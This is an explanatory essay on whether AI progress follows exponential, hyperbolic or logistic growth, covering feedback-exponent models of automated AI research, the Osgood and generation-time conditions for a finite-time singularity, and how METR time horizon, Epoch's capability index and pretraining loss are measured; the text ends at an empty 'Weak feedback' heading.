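# Finite-Time Singularity or Logistic Growth: What the Evidence Can Say About the Shape of AI Progress

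## Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A growth curve is an equation for how a quantity changes over time, and most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on one. The forecaster takes a record of past progress, such as test scores or the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, fits a curve to it and extends the curve to predict later progress. Exponential growth continues indefinitely at a constant percentage rate. Hyperbolic growth accelerates until the equation reaches infinity on a particular date, called a finite-time singularity. Logistic growth slows down and levels off at a ceiling. All three curves can pass close to the same few rising points, but they lead to very different forecasts.

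Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth differ in how their percentage growth rate changes as the quantity gets larger. The rate stays constant in exponential growth, rises in hyperbolic growth, and falls towards zero in logistic growth.

### The equations

Write x for the quantity and t for time in years, so that dx/dt is the speed at which x is rising. Exponential growth has the equation and solution

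dx/dt = kx,  x = x0 · e^(kt)

where x0 is the starting value, k is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The mathematics department of Kansas State University teaches this equation with a colony of bacteria. Every bacterium splits, so twice as many bacteria produce twice as many new ones per hour. The time x needs to double is 0.693/k, whatever the size of x. At a growth rate of 10% a year (k = 0.1), going from 1 to 2 takes 6.9 years, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes 6.9 years as well. Ten doublings, which multiply x by 1,024, take 69 years.

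For hyperbolic growth, the simplest case squares x on the right-hand side:

dx/dt = kx^2,  x = C/(ts - t)

Here C equals 1/k, and ts is the date at which the denominator reaches zero. The percentage growth rate is now kx, so it rises in proportion to x. If x again starts at 1 and k = 0.1, growth still starts at 10% a year, but ts is only ten years away. Because x is inversely proportional to the time left, x doubles whenever the time left halves. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25. The tenth ends about four days before ts, and infinitely many doublings fit into the ten years. The solution does not continue past ts; according to the Kansas State University notes, a solution of this kind exists only for a limited interval of time.

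A 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows concretely what the squared term means. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, retells it. Computing speeds have long doubled at regular intervals, a pattern known as Moore's law, through the work of human engineers. If AI systems running on those same computers took over that work, each doubling of computing speed would double the speed of the AI researchers and so halve the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and the model would reach infinite speed at the end of year four.

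The power need not be 2. In the more general equation dx/dt = kx^p, the feedback exponent p measures how strongly the size of x feeds back into its own growth. When p is 1, growth is exponential. Any constant p above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, x = C/(ts - t)^q with q = 1/(p - 1). Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues proposed an equation of this form for population in 1960, and lecture notes from Brown University still use their name for it, the Doomsday model. The date of the singularity is very sensitive to p. If x starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, the singularity is ten years away when p = 2, twenty years away when p = 1.5, and a hundred years away when p = 1.1.

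Logistic growth begins as exponential growth with a brake on it:

dx/dt = kx(1 - x/K),  x = K/(1 + (K/x0 - 1) · e^(-kt))

K is the ceiling on x. Math24's *Differential Equations* shows how to derive the solution. While x is small compared with K, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The percentage growth rate falls linearly as x rises toward K. With k = 0.1 and a ceiling of 100, growth is 9.9% a year when x is 1, 5% when x is 50 and 1% when x is 90.

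Unlike the percentage rate, the absolute gain rises before it falls. The curve adds 0.9 units a year at x = 10, a maximum of 2.5 at x = 50, and 0.9 again at x = 90. The point of fastest absolute gain is the inflection point, which in a logistic curve always comes at half the ceiling. In this example, the curve reaches it in year 46.

The table follows the three worked examples side by side, each starting from 1 with k = 0.1.

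| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 20 | 7.4 | no value | 6.9 |
| 46 | 99 | no value | 50 |
| 80 | 2,981 | no value | 97 |

The exponential and logistic columns differ by less than 2% for the first ten years, which suggests that it is hard to tell from early data whether growth has a ceiling.

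Ecologists relate the three shapes by writing the percentage growth rate as r + sx, where x is the population size and s is the effect of crowding. If s is zero, growth is exponential. If s is negative, each addition slows the rest, and growth is logistic with a ceiling at -r/s. If s is positive, each addition helps the rest, and x grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. LibreTexts' *Orthologistic solution*, part of an ecology textbook, calls this case "orthologistic" and the date of the asymptote the singularity. A forecaster who expects a singularity and one who expects a plateau may therefore disagree only about whether s is positive or negative.

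### Reading the curves on a graph

On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, exponential growth looks like a J, flat for a long while and then steep. The point where it seems to take off depends on the chart's range, and plotting ten more doublings makes the old take-off look flat. Hyperbolic growth also looks like a J but becomes vertical at ts, while logistic growth looks like an S.

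On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Taking the logarithm of the exponential solution gives ln x = ln x0 + kt, a straight line with slope k. **A straight line on a logarithmic axis therefore means exponential growth**, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. For any curve on such a chart, the slope at each point is the percentage growth rate at that moment. A hyperbola bends upwards until it is vertical, while a logistic curve bends downwards from the start, though too slightly to notice at first, and eventually becomes horizontal.

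Even perfectly logistic growth does not form an S on a logarithmic chart, because the curve flattens gradually throughout. At the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling, the slope has dropped to half its original value, but no visible change in the curve marks that point.

An upward bend on a logarithmic axis shows that the percentage growth rate is rising, which is what superexponential growth means, but it does not show that the curve will reach infinity at a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the quantity would follow e^(0.05t^2), with t in months. This growth is very fast, and it curves upwards for ever on a logarithmic axis, but the quantity is finite on every date. Whether a feedback loop produces this milder acceleration or a true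 singularity depends on how fast the loop can complete each cycle.

A more direct check for a hyperbola with p = 2 is to plot 1/x. Since 1/x equals (ts - t)/C, the points should lie on a straight line that reaches zero at ts. In the worked example, 1/x starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 every year.

### What forecasters mean by a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a date at which a formula gives an infinite value. Futurists borrowed the word for various turning points in the history of technology, which the Forethought essay says they did "often with an almost mystical undertone". The popular "Singularity" may mean the arrival of machines cleverer than people, or the point after which humans can no longer predict events. Neither requires any quantity to become infinite, so a forecaster can expect such a turning point even if growth is purely exponential. A curve for some narrow quantity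 can also have a mathematical singularity without much effect on the world.

People who fit singular equations to data typically expect the equation to stop holding before ts, because of a ceiling or some other limit it leaves out. The essay's author doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Exponential models of bacterial colonies also leave out a limit, the size of the dish, and people still use them. Those who use a hyperbola claim only that it fits some substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives.

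That part may cover a large range of ability but only a short time. Suppose the hyperbola in the table broke down at x = 1,000. It would still have correctly described a thousandfold increase and all but the last four days of the decade. Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign of where the model must fail and some new behaviour begin. The Kansas State University notes mention the free neutrons in certain nuclear reactions, where a mathematical "explosion" corresponds to a literal one. The equation correctly predicts the explosion, although no reaction releases infinitely many neutrons.

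### Three measures of AI ability

All of this assumes that x is a number. AI ability has no natural unit, and most of the data in the debate over its growth come from three quite different proxies.

**Time horizon** is the work of METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems and that introduced the measure in March 2025. It expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first estimate how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run the AI model on the tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success, which drops as tasks get longer. The task length at which that curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon works the same way. (The fitted curve happens to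 be logistic too, but it runs across short and long tasks at a single moment and says nothing about growth over time.)

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person new to the project about two hours. Models usually finish much sooner than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

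The measured horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision. Long horizons are also uncertain because the test suite has few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. The title of METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, refers to this problem by describing AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure".

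**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI computes it with a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one numerical scale. In the version that Epoch AI uses, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

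1/(1 + e^(-a(C - D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope, the expected score is 25% at an ECI of 140 and 72% at 150. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a shallow slope, the same ten points take a model only from 39% to 59%.

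ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 is not "15% better" than 130. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, which makes the index logarithmic. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line in ECI on an ordinary axis therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon and does not show that progress is merely linear.

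**Log-perplexity**, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. It involves no tasks. The model learns to make these predictions from a huge body of text during pretraining, the first stage of its development. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. Log-perplexity is the average of this loss over every token in the test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would score 1.39.

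A lower loss is better, and a fall of 0.1 means that the model gives the right token about 10% more probability on a typical prediction. Unlike the other two measures, loss cannot fall below zero, the value for a model that always gives the right token a probability of 1. Real text is never that predictable, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero.

The measure, perplexity, became central to the debate in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that AI developers adopt perplexity as a common standard. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Using one sample makes the figures consistent with each other, but they cannot be compared with other developers' figures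 because perplexity varies with the test data and with how a model splits text into tokens (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Log-perplexity also leaves out everything that developers do after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that 22-point gain would correspond to about four and a half doublings of time horizon, or a factor of roughly twenty. The same step between models would therefore appear as a roughly twentyfold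 increase on a plot of time horizon, but as almost no change on a plot of log-perplexity.

With scales like these, whether AI progress is exponential or linear depends on the measure. In chess, the standard example, programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo, the rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same record is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

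A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If x goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date. The singularity disappears only on a scale with an upper limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with a system's average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite on the day the system stops making any, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. Time horizon is much like average time between mistakes. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's suite, at any length, and a model could reach it while still learning new things more slowly than a person does.

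## What theory says about when feedback produces a singularity

In the equation dx/dt = kx^p, growth leads to a singularity whenever the feedback exponent p is above 1. Several recent attempts to work out p for AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1-β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Twice as many people working at the same time discover less than twice as much, because some repeat each other's work and all have to coordinate, so λ is at most 1 in Jones's theory. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

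The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(-β), which falls as technology advances unless L rises. If β is 0.6 and the number of researchers is fixed, doubling A reduces the growth rate to 2^-0.6, or 66%, of its earlier value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples from AI of gains that can't be repeated: developers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages used for training, and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

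A constant number of researchers therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because it had allowed the population to grow exponentially, which supplied more and more researchers. If L grows by 1% a year, A eventually grows by λ/β percent a year, or 1.33% with these numbers.

### Letting AI do the research

Once AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers no longer depends on births. Today only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Better software also lets the same computers run more AI researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose August 2026 essay *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is the fullest treatment of the mathematics, explains how economists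 put this into Jones's equation. They let A stand for the computational efficiency of AI and C for the computing power devoted to research, so that the amount of AI labour is L = C × A. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1-β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ-β)

If C stays constant, this is the equation dx/dt = kx^p again, with

**p = 1 + λ - β**

Growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β, exponential when they are equal, and slower than exponential when λ is smaller. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires the returns to research, λ/β, to exceed 1. Measured values do not settle whether AI meets this condition. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate of λ/β with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09.

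With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, p is 1.2. Each time A doubles, the extra AI labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.74, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 0.66. Together they raise the growth rate by a factor of 1.15, so each doubling takes 2^-0.2, or 0.87, times as long as the previous one. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the third 9.1. The infinite series of doublings takes 12/(1 - 0.8706), or about 93 months.

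Swapping the two values gives λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 and p = 0.8. AI researchers still help improve AI, but ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can offset, so each doubling of A takes 1.15 times as long as the last. A grows without limit, but in the long run only as the fifth power of time.

| Feedback exponent | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
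| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

Twenty doublings multiply A by about a million. With p = 1.2, they take 87 months, and the infinitely many doublings after them take the remaining six months.

These figures assume constant computing power. If C also grows exponentially, p below 1 is enough for lasting exponential growth. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to C^0.6 · A^-0.2, which stays constant once efficiency is growing three times as fast as computing power.

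They also assume that all the AI labour goes into making AI more efficient. Li and colleagues worked out what happens if some of it goes elsewhere, such as into safety research. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. In the example with p = 1.2, diverting half the labour moves it from 93 months to about 161. Diverting a share that grows with A can prevent it. To keep growth exponential in the same example, the share would have to reach 44% by the time A has grown tenfold and 82% by the time it has grown a thousandfold.

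Progress also comes in discrete steps at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth equation with one in which improvements arrive at random, and more often as A rises. The condition for a singularity stayed the same, but the single date became a range of dates, even with λ and β known exactly. In an example where the smooth equation reaches its singularity after about 17 months, improvements of 1% each gave a 90% range of 15.5 to 17.9 months. When each improvement doubled A, the range was 9.7 to 31.9 months.

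Because A is computational efficiency, the economists' equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and don't model the growth of intelligence itself. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that brought greater gains.

### Earlier models from computer science

Computer scientists had found singular equations decades earlier by thinking about the speed of computers. In the simplified version of Ray Solomonoff's model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (two years, then one year, then six months), which corresponds to p = 2.

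The original, which Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out for readers with little background in AI, is slower and includes money. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that adding an AI research community as large as the human one would cut this to two. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx,  d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the combined research community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on AI researchers and a is 0.173, which gives the four-year doubling when c = 1. As the community grows, the price of computing falls faster, and as the price falls, the same spending adds more to the community. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = a(c^2 - 1)/2 + R, and the squared term leads to a singularity at any positive level of spending.

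The date depends on R, but less than one might expect. If a year's spending would buy AI researchers equal to the whole human community at starting prices, Solomonoff's singularity comes after about 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it comes after 11 years, and at a hundredth after 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would fail near that point, but he still thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely. He considered the critical assumption to be that engineers would keep finding new technologies to make computing cheaper.

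In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much feedback such a model needs to produce a singularity. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. For example, a better sorting method might halve a computer's work, and a better chip layout might double what it does with the same number of parts. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, W = t and V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential progress. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = -1/t, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t = 0.

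Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Speed that rose only as the square of knowledge still produced a singularity, while speed that rose in proportion to knowledge gave exponential growth. Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved dx/dt = x^p to cover the cases in between and found a singularity for every p above 1, though it could be distant.

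### Superexponential growth without a singularity

Among equations of the form dA/dt = kA^p, every one that outgrows an exponential has a singularity. Ord's first result is that this is a peculiarity of powers. Suppose instead that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, climbing a small further distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over every level from the starting point A0 to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

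t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to ∞

If the integral converges, meaning that the sum is finite, A exceeds every finite level before t*. If it diverges, A may grow without limit but is finite on every date. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition, which is a version of the Osgood criterion. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) also builds on this criterion. For f(A) = kA, every doubling takes the same time, so the integral diverges. For f(A) = kA^p with p above 1, the integral converges to 1/(k(p - 1)A0^(p-1)).

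Growth does not have to follow the power law exactly to produce a singularity. Jafari and colleagues show that if A always grows at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, the same expression gives the latest possible date for the singularity. Physical limits, such as a cap on a data centre's power, rule out a singularity if they slow growth enough to make the integral diverge.

Between exponential growth and the powers above 1 lies a narrow band of functions that grow faster than A but still fail the blow-up condition. The simplest is

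dA/dt = A · log(A),  A = A0^(e^t)

This is doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3 and about 3 × 10^16 at t = 4, but it never becomes infinite. Multiplying A · log(A) by log(log(A)) gives triply exponential growth, again without a singularity. Squaring the logarithm in A · log(A) instead produces a singularity, as Moravec had also found.

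Under A · log(A), the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. Suppose the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on. At first these times fall much faster than the 12, 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months of the example with p = 1.2, and the first twenty doublings take 43 months instead of 87. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time, whereas the hyperbola completes all of its doublings in 93 months. The hyperbola does not overtake until both curves have doubled more than 1,200 times. No record of real progress could extend that far, so observers who had only the first twenty doublings would probably pick the wrong curve as the one heading for a singularity.

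AI seems unlikely to land in this band by chance. In the family kA^p, exact exponential growth already requires p to be precisely 1, and A · log(A) looks like an even finer coincidence. Ord finds it more plausible when the two factors have separate causes. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from one another, then progress is proportional to A · log(A). The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. However, duplicated effort or scarcer ideas could easily push growth out of the band, and Ord would have treated the band as a footnote if continuous equations were the only consideration.

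Growth can reach a singularity without being hyperbolic. With f(A) = e^A, A grows more slowly than any hyperbola until just before the singularity, then catches up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, says that only hyperbolic growth leads to a real singularity, which is true within the family f(A) = kA^p but not in general.

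### Why rising growth rates are not enough

The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level of A, up to infinity. Faster growth over one range can offset slower growth over another, so no measurement over a finite range can establish or rule out a future singularity unless the forecaster already knows the form of f. Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity.

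This is why monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% do not by themselves signal a singularity, which requires the growth rate to become infinite by some date. The sequence does not look hyperbolic, either. On the hyperbola x = C/(ts - t)^q, the growth rate at time t is q/(ts - t), so its reciprocal falls by the same amount every month until it reaches zero at the singularity. A hyperbola that starts at 10% with five months left would have rates of about 10%, 12.5%, 16.7%, 25% and 50%, whose reciprocals are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The reciprocals of 10%, 20% and 30% are 10, 5 and 3.3. They fall by less each time, and they never reach zero if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month. With real measurements, noise could easily hide the difference over three months.

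### Generation time

All the equations so far assume that any improvement in A immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice an AI system has to help design a successor, and developers have to train that successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one trip round this loop the generation time, and compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. With 30 metres between the two, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second. A continuous equation describes such short steps well, but in AI research a step may take months or years.

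To represent the steps, let A_n be the level after n generations, so that

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A^2, a continuous equation starting from A = 1 produces a singularity at t = 1. In discrete steps, A instead goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each generation takes a year, A grows more than three-millionfold in five years but is still finite. A stays finite for every f, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. So when generations have a fixed length, any sufficiently strong feedback produces superexponential growth without a singularity, which continuous equations allow only in a narrow band.

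A singularity requires generations to get shorter. Writing T_n for the length of the nth generation, Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher of paradoxes.
- A_n grows without limit as n increases.

Solomonoff's intervals of two years, one year, six months and so on satisfy the first condition because they add up to four years, and the second because A doubles each time. Generations whose lengths shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail the first condition because their total length grows without limit. The doublings of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months never reached infinity for the same reason.

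Neither condition can compensate for the other, as Ord shows with two imaginary loops. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. A soon becomes too large to write down, but there is no singularity because the generation times add up to infinity. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. A million generations raise A by only about 14, but A becomes infinite after about 101 months because it grows without limit and the generation times add up to that finite total.

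The theorem also shows why doubling time can mislead. In the loop that reached 3,263,442, the fifth generation alone contained almost eleven doublings, or one every five weeks. The sixth would contain almost 22. The doubling time approaches zero, but the loop has no singularity because each generation still takes a year. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, similarly warns that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next, and that the cost of checking each new system may rise.

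The same result holds in continuous time if the feedback is delayed. Li and colleagues added a delay to Jones's equation, so that the AI labour available today depends on the value of A some fixed time ago. They found that any delay, however short, removes the singularity, whatever the values of λ and β. When λ exceeds β, A instead grows doubly exponentially. With λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 and a three-month delay, the number of doublings that A has gone through eventually rises by a third every three months. The proof covers models in which all the feedback is delayed, so a second channel that worked instantly could change the result.

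These results only appear to contradict *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In that paper's model, sustained acceleration and a singularity occur under exactly the same condition, that the weakest relevant returns to research exceed 1. This is true given the model's assumptions that returns follow power laws and improvements feed back without delay. The dispute is over whether a real research loop can get arbitrarily short.

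Ord thinks that highly unlikely. A successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines may take decades to design, and a better pretraining process takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and improvements to them would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. AI could shorten each loop by a large factor, but each would probably have some minimum length, and any minimum above zero would prevent a singularity.

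### Singularities that depend on the measure

Ord shows that the choice of measure for A matters less for singularities than for acceleration. A doubly exponential quantity is superexponential, but its logarithm is only exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. If a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, its logarithm does too, no matter how many times the logarithm is taken.

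A singularity disappears when progress is measured on a scale with an upper limit. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right one year and improves steadily by two percentage points a year, reaching 100% five years later. Measured by the average number of tasks between failures, the same record goes 10, 12.5, 16.7, 25, 50 and then infinity, a perfect hyperbola with p = 2. The infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on this set of tasks.

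Physicists would call this a coordinate singularity, one that comes from how they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole gave a singularity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite without bringing an intelligence explosion any closer. It measures how long a system can keep working, whereas a singularity in the research loop depends on how quickly the system produces its successor. Even efficiency could be too narrow a measure, because current training methods work best where a computer can check the answers. Ord suggests that an AI system with unlimited computing power might still perform poorly in fields without clear right answers.

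### From acceleration to a plateau

If generation times have a minimum, growth becomes exponential once the loop reaches it. For example, if no generation in Solomonoff's series can be shorter than three months, the first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, which brings A to 16 times its starting level after 45 months. Up to that point, growth matches the hyperbola. After that, A doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold every year. At month 48, when the hyperbola would have reached infinity, A is 32 times its starting level.

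Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to pass through phases of this kind:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the research and generation times fall. The growth rate climbs, so growth is superexponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Fully automated research continues at a much faster exponential rate.
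4. A approaches a ceiling, the growth rate falls, and the curve flattens out as a logistic curve does.

The second phase ends gradually, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly as generation times approach their minimum. A hyperbola would therefore fit the beginning of that phase better than its end. The sequence assumes that each generation improves A by a constant proportion. If each added only a constant amount, the third phase would be a straight line on a linear axis.

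In Jones's equation, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows growth but never stops it. Ord attributes this lack of a ceiling to the simplicity of the power law rather than to anything economists have discovered about research. He suggests that some problems may be beyond any reasoner, and that progress could stop well before that, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. A plateau could therefore be far below the highest possible intelligence, and two explosions that began from different AI systems might level off at different heights.

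The third phase could bring drastic change without a singularity. If automation sped up the original curve tenfold without changing its shape, each year would bring as much progress as humans would have made in a decade.

### The case for the hyperbola

Most people who use hyperbolic models already expect the equation to fail before the singularity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in a finite system to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve "far before hitting the singularity", but say that nobody knows when those frictions would start to slow automated AI research.

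The hyperbola is simpler, with only one more parameter than an exponential, and Jones's equation gives a reason for that parameter's value. A model with generation times, a minimum and a ceiling is more realistic, but nobody has measured several of its parameters, and with enough free parameters a modeller can fit almost any record.

How long the approximation holds depends mainly on the generation time. A continuous equation works well as long as A changes little within one generation, and it has clearly failed once A doubles within one. In the example with p = 1.2, where the first doubling takes 12 months, the doubling time falls to three months after ten doublings. With three-month generations, the hyperbola could therefore be a reasonable guide for most of a thousandfold rise, which takes nearly six years. With one-week generations, it could be a reasonable guide for about 28 doublings,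 a factor of more than 200 million.

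## Why the early part of a curve says little about its end

A forecaster could calculate the rest of the curve from the feedback exponent, the generation time and the ceiling, but has to estimate them from a record that covers only the early part. That record usually gives a good estimate of the current growth rate, but contains very little information about a distant ceiling or weak feedback. The same problem arises with any growing quantity, and much of the research on it comes from studies of epidemics and the spread of new technologies.

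### A distant ceiling

Suppose that x is 1 today and follows a logistic curve, and that it would double every four months if nothing held it back, so that k is 0.1733 a month. With a ceiling of 100, the bracket in the logistic equation, 1 - x/K, equals 0.99. The ceiling therefore lowers today's growth rate by only 1%, which lengthens the doubling time from 4 months to 4.04. AI measurements are nowhere near precise enough to detect this, as the wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon illustrates. Yet the inflection point is little more than two years away:

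ln(K/x0 - 1)/k = ln(99)/0.1733 = 26.5 months

If the ceiling is 10,000 instead, it lowers today's growth rate by 0.01%, and the inflection comes after 53 months. The two curves look the same today, although one levels off a hundred times higher than the other.

Waiting for more data helps distinguish the two ceilings, but slowly. After one year, x would be 7.5 under the lower ceiling and 8.0 under the higher one, and after two years it would be 39 or 64. Older data help even less, because two years ago x was about 1/64 and a ceiling of 100 would have lowered its growth rate by less than 0.02%.

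This example assumes that the curve is exactly logistic, which makes the problem easier than it is. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, wrote the general equation for an S-curve as dx/dt = k · H(x) · x, where H is a damping term that falls from 1 to 0 as x approaches the ceiling. In a logistic curve, H falls in a straight line from the start, so three perfect measurements are enough to calculate the ceiling. But H may instead stay at 1 until x is halfway to the ceiling. Growth is then exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before it would not reveal the ceiling.

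The first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts, and their purchases may not help predict how many cautious people will follow. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two outbreaks of a disease in populations with different levels of immunity. The case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so any forecast based on those 18 days would have been the same for both.

### Weak feedback

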